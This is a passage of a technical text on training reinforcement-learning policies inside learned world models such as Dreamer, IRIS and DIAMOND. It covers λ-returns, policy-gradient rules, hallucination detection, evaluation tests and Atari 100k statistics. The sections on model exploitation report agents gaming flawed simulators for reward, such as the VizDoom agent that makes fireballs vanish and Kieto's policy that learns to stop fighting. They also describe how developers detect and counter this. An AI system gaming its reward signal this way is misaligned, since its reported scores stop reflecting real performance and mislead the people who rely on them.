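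A stricter threshold will usually miss more real successes as well. In the example above, suppose the judge now approves only half of the successes but just 5% of the failures. It would then label about ten attempts as successes, and about half of them would be real, compared with little more than a quarter before. The policy has fewer successes to learn from, but the tradeoff is usually worthwhile because the policy learns the wrong behaviour from failures labelled as successes.

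## Training the policy on imagined rollouts

Once a world model can predict rewards and episode ends, a fairly ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy inside it. Dreamer, IRIS and DIAMOND all use actor-critic learning, which trains the policy (the "actor") together with a value network (the "critic").

### One update, step by step

DIAMOND's update on an Atari game goes as follows:

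1. The program draws 32 short segments at random from the store of real play. Each supplies four real frames with their actions. The policy and the reward network both have a recurrent memory, so they process these frames first to fill it.
2. The policy and the diffusion model take turns for 15 steps. The program draws each action at random, using the policy's probabilities.
3. The reward network assigns each step a reward of −1, 0 or 1 and predicts whether the episode has ended. Losing a life counts as an ending.
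4. The value network estimates the discounted reward that will follow each frame.
5. The program combines the predicted rewards, endings and values into a return for each step. It then moves the value network's estimates toward these returns and makes actions that turned out better than estimated more likely.

The world model stays fixed while the policy trains. Each policy update in DIAMOND uses 32 imagined rollouts of 15 steps, or 480 steps in total. DIAMOND makes 400 updates for every 100 real steps, so its policy trains on 1,920 imagined steps for each real one.

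IRIS runs the same kind of loop for 600 rounds, but its policy starts learning only after round 50, when the replay buffer holds 10,000 real environment steps. If it started earlier, the policy would mostly learn from a world model that cannot yet generate the game's frames. IRIS stops collecting real data after round 500, so the policy trains for the final 100 rounds without new real experience.

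### Why a value network has to finish the rollout

Rollouts are short mainly because prediction errors compound, and also because each generated step takes computing time. Fifteen steps cover one second of an Atari game, or three quarters of a second of Minecraft, where finding a diamond may take 20 minutes.

The discount factor γ shows how much a short rollout leaves out. If an agent earned the same reward at every step forever, the share of its return that came after the first H steps would be γ to the power H:

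| Agent | Horizon H | Discount γ | Share of return beyond the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Dreamer | 15 | 0.99 | 86% |
| IRIS | 20 | 0.995 | 90% |
| DreamerV3 | 15 | 0.997 | 96% |
| DIAMOND | 15 | 0.985 | 80% |

A policy trained to maximise only the rewards inside the rollout would not account for later rewards, which make up most of the return. Hafner and colleagues tested this by removing the value network from the first Dreamer. The resulting policy could still do tasks that mostly need quick reactions, such as walking, but did poorly on tasks such as the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright. With a horizon of 20 steps, the full agent beat both the version without a value network and PlaNet's search on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four. It was also much less sensitive to the choice of horizon.

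The value network can account for rewards beyond the end of a rollout because it learns partly from its own estimates. Suppose one rollout ends just before a reward and another, starting from a later state, reaches it. The second rollout raises the estimated value of the states near the reward. When a later rollout ends in one of those states, the estimates for its earlier states rise too. Value estimates spread backward through overlapping rollouts in this way, much as they did in Sutton's maze.

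With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, the value of a reward 24,000 steps away (20 minutes of Minecraft) shrinks to practically zero, so DreamerV3 depends on the milestone rewards along the way.

### The λ-return

The program needs a target for the value network at each step of the rollout. It could add one predicted reward to the value of the next state, but this relies heavily on the value network, which is poor early in training. It could instead add up all the predicted rewards and use only the value of the final state, but then the target depends on whatever happened to occur in that one rollout. The λ-return is a weighted average of these options and the ones in between:

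Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ₊₁ is the estimated value of the next state, and cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At the end of the rollout, the estimated value of the last state replaces Rₜ₊₁ because there is no later return. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout. The Dreamer versions, IRIS and DIAMOND all set it to 0.95.

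The calculation runs backward from the last step, as in the short program that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints. Take a rollout of three steps with γ = 0.997, rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and next-state values of 0.5, 0.8 and 2.0:

- R₃ = 1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 2.0 + 0.95 × 2.0) = 2.99
- R₂ = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 2.99) = 2.88
- R₁ = 0 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 2.88) = 2.75

The value network had estimated 0.5 for the second state and 0.8 for the third. The rollout led to a reward and then to a promising state, so the new targets are 2.88 and 2.99, and training raises both estimates.

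With λ = 0, the first return would be 0.997 × 0.5 = 0.50, and the first action would receive no credit for the reward until later updates raised the value of the second state. With λ = 1, the first return would be 2.98 and would not depend on the intermediate estimates.

The episode-end prediction matters just as much. If the model had predicted that the episode ended with the third step, the value of 2.0 would have dropped out and the returns would have been 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00. When a model misses an ending, the returns therefore include rewards the policy could never collect.

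The DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 papers have vₜ where the DreamerV2, IRIS and DIAMOND papers have vₜ₊₁. vₜ₊₁ fits the numbering used here, because vₜ already includes the reward rₜ, and adding rₜ to vₜ would count it twice.

### Keeping the value network stable

When a value network learns from its own estimates, its targets can shift as it trains. DreamerV2 computes the targets with a copy of the network that it refreshes only every 100 updates. DreamerV3 uses the current network but penalises it when its predictions differ from those of a running average of its earlier versions.

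DreamerV3 also trains its value network on recorded real sequences, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for imagined ones. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, this helps where rewards are hard to predict. A real reward that the model failed to predict can still influence the policy through the value estimates, so DreamerV3's policy is slightly less isolated from real rewards than those of IRIS and DIAMOND.

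### Two ways to improve the policy

The first Dreamer improves its policy by calculating gradients through the world model. In a control task, an action is a set of numbers, such as how strongly to drive each joint. Because every part of the model is differentiable, Dreamer can calculate how the imagined return would change if the policy had driven a joint slightly harder at step 3. It traces the effect through each later state, reward and value, then adjusts the policy to increase the return. A model-free agent cannot do this because the real environment provides no gradients.

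IRIS and DIAMOND use REINFORCE, an older rule that needs only the outcome. For each imagined step, the policy's loss is

−ln π(aₜ) · (Rₜ − vₜ) − η · entropy

where π(aₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The difference Rₜ − vₜ is called the advantage, and the program treats it as a fixed number. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In the worked example, the second action has an advantage of 2.88 − 0.5 = 2.38, so its probability rises.

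Subtracting vₜ reduces noise. If every return in a game lay between 100 and 101, raw returns would push up the probability of every action the policy tried, good or bad. The entropy term rewards the policy for varying its actions, so it does not settle on one too early.

The two methods trade off noise against bias. REINFORCE's gradient estimates are correct on average, but each one uses only how well an action turned out in a single rollout. The estimates are therefore noisy, and the method needs many rollouts. Gradients through the model are much less noisy, but they are exact only if actions and states can vary smoothly, and the choice between "left" and "right" in an Atari game is discrete. DreamerV2 approximates such choices as continuous, which introduces bias. In its experiments, REINFORCE did substantially better on Atari, and gradients through the model did substantially better on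 continuous control.

REINFORCE suits IRIS and DIAMOND because their actions are discrete and plentiful imagined rollouts make its noisy gradient estimates tolerable. Backpropagating through the world model instead would also require sending gradients through 16 token choices per frame in IRIS or three denoising steps in DIAMOND. DreamerV3 switched to REINFORCE for both discrete and continuous actions, so backpropagating through the model to train the policy is no longer standard even in the Dreamer family.

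More rollouts cannot average away every error, though. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the errors in predicted rewards are random with an average of zero, REINFORCE still gives the right update direction on average, and the extra noise shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. Systematic errors remain however many rollouts are used. If a reward model overrates one kind of state, for example, even very large batches push the policy toward that state. Cheap, noisy reward labels can therefore be worth using, as long as their errors don't consistently lean in one direction.

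REINFORCE is also sensitive to the scale of rewards, since an advantage of 500 changes the policy far more than one of 0.5. Large advantages can outweigh the entropy bonus, so an entropy weight that works in one game can fail in another. DIAMOND avoids this by reducing every reward to its sign. DreamerV3 keeps reward sizes and divides returns by their typical range, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile so that a few lucky episodes do not distort it. It never divides by less than 1, because when rewards are rare and returns are near zero, dividing by a tiny range would turn noise into large updates.

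### What the policy takes in, and where it starts

Dreamer's policy can be a simple network without memory because the latent state already summarises the past. The policies in IRIS and DIAMOND take frames instead, so they include a recurrent layer to summarise the past. Before each rollout, IRIS runs the 20 preceding real frames through this layer so that the policy starts with the same information about the recent past that it would have in the real game.

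Because rollouts start from recorded experience, the policy can practise late stages of a game directly, beginning from any position in the recordings.

The agents differ in how many rollouts they start from each recorded sequence. The first Dreamer and DreamerV2 train on batches of 50 sequences of 50 steps and start a rollout from every step, which gives 2,500 rollouts per batch. This takes little extra compute because training the world model already produces the latent states, but neighbouring starting points are nearly identical. Dreamer 4 starts only one rollout from each sequence. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, this makes the data more varied and saves memory, which is a greater concern for a transformer with a long context than for a small recurrent network.

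### Dreamer 4 uses only the sign

To ignore the size of the advantage, Dreamer 4's learning rule, PMPO, divides all imagined steps into those where the action did at least as well as the value network estimated, D⁺, and those where it did worse, D⁻. The policy's loss is

0.5 × (average of ln π over D⁻) − 0.5 × (average of ln π over D⁺) + 0.3 × KL[π ‖ π_prior]

Minimising the first two terms makes actions that went worse than estimated less likely and those that went better more likely. The program averages each group separately, so both have equal influence whatever their size. If 900 steps in a batch went better than estimated and 100 went worse, each of the 100 counts nine times as much as each of the 900.

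PMPO suits an agent that learns 20 tasks at once because tasks with large returns cannot dominate those with small returns, even without normalisation. The drawback is that rare but large gains count for little. Suppose an action loses 0.1 nine times out of ten and gains 5 the tenth time. Its average advantage is +0.41, so REINFORCE makes it more likely. But if the groups of positive and negative advantages are about the same size, PMPO makes it less likely, because nine of its ten outcomes are negative.

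*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024), which introduced PMPO, also describes a softer version that turns an action's estimated value into a probability that the action is good. An estimate of 0.1 gives a probability of 55% and an estimate of 2 gives 98%, whereas Dreamer 4's version treats both estimates the same.

The last term pulls the policy toward π_prior, the frozen cloned policy. The original method measured this difference in the opposite direction, and a choice between two actions shows what the change does:

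| | Players' probability for action A | Policy's probability for action A | KL[π ‖ π_prior] | KL[π_prior ‖ π] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy drops a common action | 50% | 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| Policy adopts a rare action | 0.1% | 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

With Dreamer 4's direction, shown in the third column of numbers, the policy incurs a small penalty for dropping a habit of the players and a large one for taking up an action they almost never chose. It can stop doing what works badly, but it has trouble moving into situations that the recordings do not cover.

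### Learning without new data

If a world model wrongly predicted that hitting stone by hand yields iron, an online agent would try this in the real game and get nothing, and the next round of training would correct the model. Dreamer 4 learns offline, so its policy would keep training on the error until the final test.

Keeping the policy close to the players' behavior reduces this risk, since the model is most accurate where it has the most data, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. The policy can choose more consistently among actions players took, skip their detours and combine good moves from different recordings. It is unlikely to discover a technique that no player used, even if the model would simulate it correctly. This is consistent with the Minecraft results, where imagination training made Dreamer 4 faster and more reliable at steps the players had demonstrated.

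The weight of 0.3 controls how strongly training pulls the policy toward the cloned one. At a weight of zero, nothing would discourage the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes, while a very large weight would leave the cloned policy unchanged. The best value presumably depends on how good the recordings are, since a strong pull does little harm when the recorded play is expert but preserves its faults when it is mediocre.

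*DreamFormer* describes an alternative called Dream Imitation, which builds the pull into the reward. Rollouts start from states in an expert's recordings, and at each step the policy earns

(s_E · s_π) / max(‖s_E‖, ‖s_π‖)²

where s_E is the expert's latent state at that moment and s_π is the policy's. The reward is 1 if the two states are identical and falls as they diverge. The method needs no reward labels. Unlike plain cloning, it also trains the policy on the consequences of its own actions, so the policy can learn to recover after a small mistake. But the highest possible reward goes to matching the expert exactly, so the method cannot teach the policy to do better.

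### Searching with the model instead

A world model can also help an agent choose actions while it plays. Before each move, MuZero runs a search that simulates many possible continuations in its latent space, concentrates on the promising ones and picks an action based on the results. EfficientZero adapts MuZero to small amounts of data, partly by training the model's predicted states to match the states it later encodes from real frames.

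Other agents train the policy only on real experience. SPR, for example, is a model-free agent that also learns to predict its own representations a few steps ahead. It uses this prediction only to help the network learn which features of the image matter.

Micheli and colleagues list results for all three approaches on Atari 100k, and Alonso and colleagues add DIAMOND's:

| Agent | What the model is for | Mean human-normalised score | Games above the human score |
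|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | learning representations | 0.616 | 6 of 26 |
| MuZero | search before each move | 0.562 | 5 of 26 |
| EfficientZero | search before each move | 1.943 | 14 of 26 |
| IRIS | imagination training | 1.046 | 10 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | imagination training | 1.459 | 11 of 26 |

EfficientZero leads the listed methods on this benchmark, which shows that a world model can be used efficiently without imagination training. The comparison is somewhat uneven because, as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* notes, EfficientZero also resets levels early, which gives it more varied data. EfficientZero trained in seven hours on four consumer graphics cards, while IRIS took 3.5 days on one data-centre card, but EfficientZero needed a more complicated distributed program.

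MuZero searches with its model before every move, while agents trained in imagination, such as IRIS and Dreamer, simulate the future only during training. Their policies still need parts of the world model to process real frames, but skipping the search reduces computation during play. This can also shorten training, because the agent has to play to collect data. The first Dreamer took about three hours per million real steps, while PlaNet, which searched instead, took 11.

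When the model is slightly wrong, search has the same advantage as Mirror's replanning, because each decision starts from the real situation. Training in imagination can build the model's mistake into the policy, which then repeats it until new data and further training correct it. The two methods can be combined, and Micheli and colleagues suggest adding search to an agent trained in imagination.

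## How imagined rollouts go wrong and how to detect it

A policy trained in imagination learns the world model's mistakes along with the game. Some mistakes arise because the model builds on its own earlier predictions, others because its memory is short or its training data has gaps. The most damaging mistakes raise the predicted reward, because training then steers the policy toward them.

### Errors that accumulate

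During training, a world model predicts each frame from recorded frames. In a rollout it predicts from its own earlier output, so a flaw in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. The input drifts away from anything in the recordings and the predictions get worse, a problem called compounding error.

Suppose each generated frame has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting mistake, such as a missing enemy. Then 86% of 15-step rollouts (0.99 to the power 15) would contain no lasting mistakes, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step rollouts would. About 92% of the steps in the short rollouts would come before any mistake, compared with about 10% in the long ones. Even with a 0.1% error rate, only 37% of the long rollouts would be free of lasting mistakes.

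In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 tasks, largely following Dreamer 4's design. As an example of hallucination, they describe a Pong ball that jumps back into play when a player scores.

A rollout has clearly failed when its error is larger than the error from predicting that nothing changes. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) applied this check to a model of a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The model tracks the position, health and other properties of 206 units instead of generating images. In games that the policy had played, an early version of the model failed the check for hero and tower health after 200 ticks (steps of the game's clock).

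Disagreement between repeated predictions is another warning sign, and measuring it doesn't require a recording for comparison. Hansen and Wang generate the next step several times from the same past and action, but with different random noise. On 9,000 unseen sequences of 24 frames, the model's errors were larger where the results disagreed more. Hansen and Wang divide the disagreement by the amount of motion, because busy scenes raise it anyway. Random events can still cause false alarms. If an opponent may enter from either side, a correct model should also give different results.

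The usual remedy is to keep rollouts short and start each one from a real observation. Short rollouts rely heavily on the value network, which has to estimate the 80% to 96% of the return that lies beyond the horizon. Another remedy is to make the model itself more stable, which Dreamer 4 does by adding slight noise to past frames. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a model of a four-legged robot that stayed coherent for 160 steps, while a version trained with a fixed rollout length of eight steps collapsed. Policies trained with the two models showed no clear difference, so a more stable model does not necessarily produce a better policy.

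Policies can learn from long rollouts. Kieto's policy trained on rollouts of 1,400 ticks and then won real games. But the model had trained on its own predictions over spans of up to 4,096 ticks, and hand-coded rules supplied the timing of new units. A video model has no such rules to help keep its predictions accurate.

### Objects that change once out of view

A world model can use only what fits in its context or memory. If a player turns away from a house for longer than the context or memory covers, the model generates a plausible house instead of the same one. The limit is 9.6 seconds for Dreamer 4 and about a minute for Genie 3, while DIAMOND's Counter-Strike model can lose a room as soon as the player faces a wall.

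Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a four-legged robot to push a cube into a goal. The robot's camera often loses sight of the cube, so their main world model, a version of Dreamer 4's, uses up to 96 past frames, or about 19 seconds. They also trained a much smaller model of the DreamerV3 type. In a rollout that began with the cube hidden, the smaller model kept making a cube appear.

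Frame-by-frame quality scores can miss this failure because each frame may look fine on its own. A better test is to turn the camera away for longer than the model's context, turn back, and compare the scene with the first frame.

A longer context takes more computation. At 256 tokens per frame, 96 frames are 24,576 tokens. A recurrent memory needs much less computation, but it compresses the past and may lose the object. Short rollouts also help. In a 15-step rollout, most of Dreamer 4's 192-frame context is still real frames, so the main risk is to objects that left the view before that context began.

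### Events the player did not cause

A common weakness of world models is that they can almost ignore the action and still predict the next frame fairly well from the scene alone. Oasis, a Minecraft model, showed this when it added whole structures after a player had placed a few blocks.

Hansen and Wang call this action marginalisation, because the model predicts what happens on average over the actions the player might have taken. They detect it by shuffling the actions among the clips in a batch. If the prediction error hardly rises when each clip gets another clip's actions, the model is not using the actions.

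The content can also be wrong before the rollout starts. Given a maze it has not trained on, a tokeniser may place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data, so the policy would practise in the wrong maze from the first step. To catch such cases, Hansen and Wang decode a predicted frame into an image, encode the image again and measure how much the code changes. A third signal measures how much the prediction shifts between denoising steps.

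They blame uneven data for all of these failures. In their recordings, the 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the total and the 20 with the fewest only 0.7%. Sampling every task equally, instead of every frame, improved all three warning signals and the rollouts without extra resources. But resampling cannot supply actions missing from the recordings, such as the mid-air jumps that Counter-Strike players rarely try, so someone has to record them.

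Better data coverage would not let a model with a 9.6-second context use information from a minute ago, so Hansen and Wang go too far when they conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue".

### Places the agent never reached

An agent that collects its own data can only record what it has reached. This causes the double exploration problem that Micheli and colleagues encountered in Frostbite, where IRIS had to find each new level in the real game and then again in imagination.

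Sharper frames do not make up for a level missing from the recordings. Alonso and colleagues report that DIAMOND scored 274 in Frostbite (about 0.05 human-normalised), hardly more than IRIS's 259, but 8,610 in Krull (about 6.6 human-normalised), where levels change often.

Like STORM, TWM and CURL got further in Frostbite with the same 100,000 actions. TWM, which also trains its policy inside a transformer world model, scored 1,476, and CURL, a model-free agent, scored 1,227.

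If the training recordings lack a level of the game, the held-out recordings lack it too, so the gap does not show up in prediction error. Counting the recorded frames from each part of the game is a better check. If the score in the real game stops rising while prediction error keeps falling, the agent may be stuck in a part of the game that the model already simulates well.

The remedy is to send the agent where the model is weak. Hansen and Wang simulate candidate action sequences 32 steps ahead, choose the one with the strongest warning signals, carry it out in the real environment, and plan again after 16 steps. With as few as 50 real trajectories, their model adapted to environments it had never trained on, and the results came close to those from data collected by people. However, the method uses real experience to explore unfamiliar places instead of rewarding ones. It also needs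 a live environment, and a 32-step search may be too short to find a sequence like the one that ends Frostbite's first level.

### Policies that profit from the model's mistakes

Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the highest predicted reward, and exploiting a mistake in the model can earn more reward than playing well. This problem is called model exploitation. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a clear case in a learned model of the shooting game VizDoom, where the agent earned reward for each step it survived. In some rollouts, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish.

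Ha and Schmidhuber's agent received the world model's internal memory as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This makes it easier for the agent to find ways to exploit the model's errors. Dreamer's policies have the same kind of access.

The remedy was to make the model more random by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how widely its samples vary. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game, where an episode lasts at most 2,100 steps:

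| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent therefore scored nearly perfectly in the model but did worse in the real game than random play, which survives 210 steps. Raising the temperature made the agent's tricks for exploiting the model unreliable, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn. The method therefore makes the model less realistic on purpose, and the temperature has to be chosen by testing agents in the real game, because the worst setting gives the highest scores in the model.

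Greater accuracy does not remove the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them in the opposite order. The paper proves that if the set of possible policies is rich enough, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same.

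Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also gives a condition that rules out large ones. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than ε in the model and by more than ε the other way in reality, as long as

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state, over all states and actions. The left side is the effective horizon, about 333 steps for DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997. To rule out reversals larger than 33 points, a tenth of the highest possible return, δ would have to be below about 0.0003. This is a worst-case guarantee for environments with finitely many states, and many policies never meet the worst case. But it depends on the model's worst error, so a low average error cannot satisfy it.

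### A collapse that only real games revealed

Kieto's experiment shows how hard it is to notice exploitation from inside the model. After every update, Kieto tested the policy in 60 real games on each side of the map against the game's built-in AI opponent. On the favourable side, the policy won about half of its games at its best, but within six updates it was winning eight or fewer. This happened repeatedly, with nine resets over two runs, and a lower learning rate did not delay the decline.

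Nothing Kieto measured inside the model during a collapse tracked real wins. The correlations for predicted reward, predicted deaths and the policy's randomness were all at most 0.37 in absolute value. Kills and deaths in the real games tracked wins closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model overestimated the reward for safely collecting experience points, and a penalty for dying made fights look even worse.

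Amigo and colleagues found cruder exploits when they trained a humanoid robot to lift a box by its handle. In one rollout, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into the hand. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and an "invisible force" pulled the box toward it.

### What fresh data and penalties achieve

Fine-tuning the world model on new data from the policy that exploits its errors corrects those errors. Amigo and colleagues ran their flawed policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and fine-tuned the model on the recordings. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. Their evidence that this worked is a visual comparison of rollouts, in which the box no longer jumps or slides after fine-tuning. The drawback is that a policy that has learned false physics must run on a real robot.

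Kieto measured the gain from retraining a world model on games played by the policy. The model predicted the right number of tower falls on its original training data, but 1.79 times the real number on the policy's games. After retraining on such games, its predictions were within 16% of the real number. With the policy's training otherwise unchanged, using the retrained model raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7).

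To stop the collapse, Kieto's training also penalises the policy for moving away from an anchor, the version that has done best in real games so far. In a comparison from the same starting policy, dropping the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, while the anchor prevented it. The anchor penalty is 0.3 × KL[anchor ‖ policy], with the two policies in the opposite order from Dreamer 4's, so it is large when the policy stops doing something the anchor does often. This suits a collapse in which the policy stopped fighting.

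With the anchor and without the penalty for dying, the policy needed no resets over 69 updates, and its win rate rose from 53% to 70% in games that Kieto had not used for any decision. The 70% applies only to the favourable side of the map, where the opponent wins every game against itself. Neither the policy nor the opponent wins from the other side. The project also used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, so it is evidence about exploitation of the world model, not about reducing the number of real games needed.

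An uncertainty penalty needs no new data. The policy trains on

predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where the uncertainty is often the disagreement among several copies of the model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the four-legged robot experiments of *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, a policy trained without the penalty earned more predicted reward but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty brought predicted and simulator rewards closer together but also lowered the predicted reward. A smaller gap is therefore not proof of a better policy, because it can close without any rise in real performance.

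Robot systems that classify whole attempts as successes or failures can use a simpler check. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* describes regenerating each imagined success with new random noise and discarding it if the second version fails. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead uses a model that gives rollouts a continuous hallucination score, which limits how much false predictions influence the policy.

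These methods assume that the model's uncertainty is high where it is wrong. Amigo and colleagues tested this on 64 unseen robot recordings by measuring the ratio of the spread of a model's samples to their error. The ratio was 0.665 for the large diffusion model and 0.275 for the small DreamerV3-type model, which they call "confidently wrong". An uncertainty penalty based on such samples would miss many of the smaller model's errors.

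### Why good video does not guarantee a good policy

If a world model makes the Pong ball jump back into play after a point, a video-quality score such as FVD would barely change, because the ball covers only a few pixels and the frames before and after the jump look like ordinary Pong. But a policy trained in that model might never learn that missing the ball is bad. FVD also doesn't measure predicted rewards or endings, and a model whose output didn't depend on the player's actions could still score well by generating typical play.

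Such scores also depend on which clips are used. Developers usually compute them on recordings similar to the training data, but the policy learns from the states it visits itself. Kieto's model was well calibrated on such recordings but badly wrong on the states its policy visited.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, separate three claims that demonstration videos tend to blur. A model is plausible if its futures preserve the structure of the scene, controllable if it also predicts how actions change those futures, and actionable if its predictions measurably improve decisions. FVD tests only part of plausibility.

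The kind of error also shapes what the policy learns. Kieto's model reproduced only 17% of the real stuns (attacks that briefly disable a hero), and its heroes died too rarely, by a factor of 2.4. The policy won by taking towers and hardly learned to fight as a team. It used a stun before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the opponent. This weakness was predicted by checking each game mechanic separately, and could not have been predicted from an average score.

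FVD is still useful for discarding poor video models early, especially when the policy takes images as input.

### Five tests, in order

The order below runs roughly from cheap to expensive, so that a bad model fails before it uses up much real experience.

1. Replay recorded actions. Start the model from a recorded frame that it has not trained on, supply the recorded actions and compare the frames, as Micheli and colleagues did with Pong. Measure the error over at least the length of the rollouts the policy will use, and score important objects separately from the background. Kieto's debugging tool shows the real and the simulated game side by side and lists the true and predicted properties of each unit. In one case, it revealed that the model had simulated 269 uses of abilities where the real game had 95. Random events will differ between the two versions, so compare how often they happen,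 not when.

2. Change the actions. From the same frame, try "left", "right", no action and an action that should have no effect, and then run Hansen and Wang's shuffling test. Replay alone cannot show whether the model has learned what an action causes, because every recorded action comes with its usual result. If the real environment can save and restore its state, as Kieto's can, run the alternative actions there too and compare the outcomes.

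3. Let a person attempt tasks in the model. In the test of Dreamer 4, a player completed 14 of 16 tasks. Amigo and colleagues had people explore their robot models through virtual-reality headsets to find weak spots, and then recorded more data there. This works only if a person can perform the robot's actions. The person should also try to cheat, for instance by reaching the goal without doing the work. Passing this test does not rule out exploitation, because a policy tries far more actions than any person can.

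4. Compare predicted with real return, using several policies of different quality. *GroundedDream* (2026) ran successive versions of a robot policy in several world models and in a physics simulator. Two of the world models overestimated success, most of all for the weaker versions, which made good and bad policies look too similar. A test of only the best policy would have hidden much of this. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences on the acrobot task, probably because its method plans over a short horizon and replans at every step. The number of real trials matters as well, since eight successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

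5. Test again after each policy update. Kieto's policy could collapse within four updates, so a test at the end of training would have shown the failure but not when it began. Kieto returns to the last good policy if three tests in a row show less than half its wins. The final result should come from games that played no part in choosing the policy. The version that looked best before continuous retraining began won 45% of the games used for selection but only 34% of fresh ones. An offline agent such as Dreamer 4 cannot take this step without giving up the advantage of training offline, so its developers have to rely on the first three tests and on a penalty that keeps the policy close to the recordings.

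## Checking a claim of sample efficiency

The main argument for training in a learned simulator is that it saves real experience, and developers most often try to show this on Atari 100k. The benchmark gives every agent the same amount of real play, so a higher score should mean a more efficient agent, but the ranking depends on how one averages scores across the 26 games and sometimes on who ran the code.

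### Scores from 2019 to 2024

Alonso and colleagues compared DIAMOND with five earlier agents that learn inside a world model. The table gives the year each agent first appeared and its human-normalised scores.

| Agent | Year | Mean | IQM | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.332 | 0.130 | 1 of 26 |
| IRIS | 2022 | 1.046 | 0.501 | 10 of 26 |
| TWM | 2023 | 0.956 | 0.459 | 8 of 26 |
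| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.097 | 0.497 | 9 of 26 |
| STORM | 2023 | 1.266 | 0.636 | 10 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 1.459 | 0.641 | 11 of 26 |

Newer agents passed all of these numbers in 2025. The amount of progress depends on the metric. From IRIS to DIAMOND, the mean rose by 0.41 but the IQM rose by only 0.14, and DIAMOND beat the human reference in just one more game than IRIS did.

### Where DIAMOND's mean comes from

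The human reference score is 12 points above random play in Boxing and about 42,000 points above it in Seaquest, so one extra point in Boxing raises the mean human-normalised score about as much as 3,500 extra points in Seaquest.

DIAMOND's normalised score is 7.23 in Boxing, 6.57 in Krull and 4.54 in Breakout. These three games account for 48% of its total over all 26. Its mean over the other 23 is 0.85, below the human level. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) names the same three games as easy for reinforcement learning agents to master and says that they inflate the mean.

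Failing at one game lowers the mean much less than a very high score can raise it. Relative to human-level play, an agent that learns nothing in Seaquest lowers its mean by about 0.04, while DIAMOND's Boxing score raises its mean by 0.24.

The median gives a different order. In a later table from Kim and colleagues, DIAMOND's median is 0.373, behind STORM's 0.425 and DreamerV3's 0.485.

The IQM pools all the runs of all the games (130 runs for DIAMOND), drops the lowest and highest quarter and averages the rest. DIAMOND and STORM tie on this measure, as Alonso and colleagues acknowledge. But the tie depends on STORM's score of 33.5 in Freeway, which relied on a recorded demonstration. Kim and colleagues list STORM's Freeway score as 0, which lowers its IQM to 0.561, so DIAMOND is ahead on equal data.

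STORM does slightly better than DIAMOND on the optimality gap (0.472 against 0.480), even though it scores zero in Freeway. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below the human score, counting any score above human level as no shortfall. Someone who wants an agent that copes with most games has little reason to prefer either.

### Five runs per game

An agent's score also varies between training runs, because each run starts from random weights and involves random choices. Alonso and colleagues trained DIAMOND five times on each game, a common number for this benchmark.

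*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) explains the limitations of reporting one aggregate number from a few runs. Most papers on this benchmark now follow its recommendations, which include reporting the IQM and confidence intervals. The usual interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which draws five runs per game at random from the five that exist, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the aggregate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

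Intervals for single games can be very wide. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists the model-free agent SPR at 180 points in Bank Heist, with an interval from 34 to 432. From the average alone, a reader could infer little about the score of the next run.

The bootstrap also captures only the variation between runs of the same code. Different implementations add more. DreamerV3 appears in four recent tables with four different results:

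- Alonso and colleagues give a mean of 1.097 and an IQM of 0.497.
- Kim and colleagues give 1.124 and 0.487.
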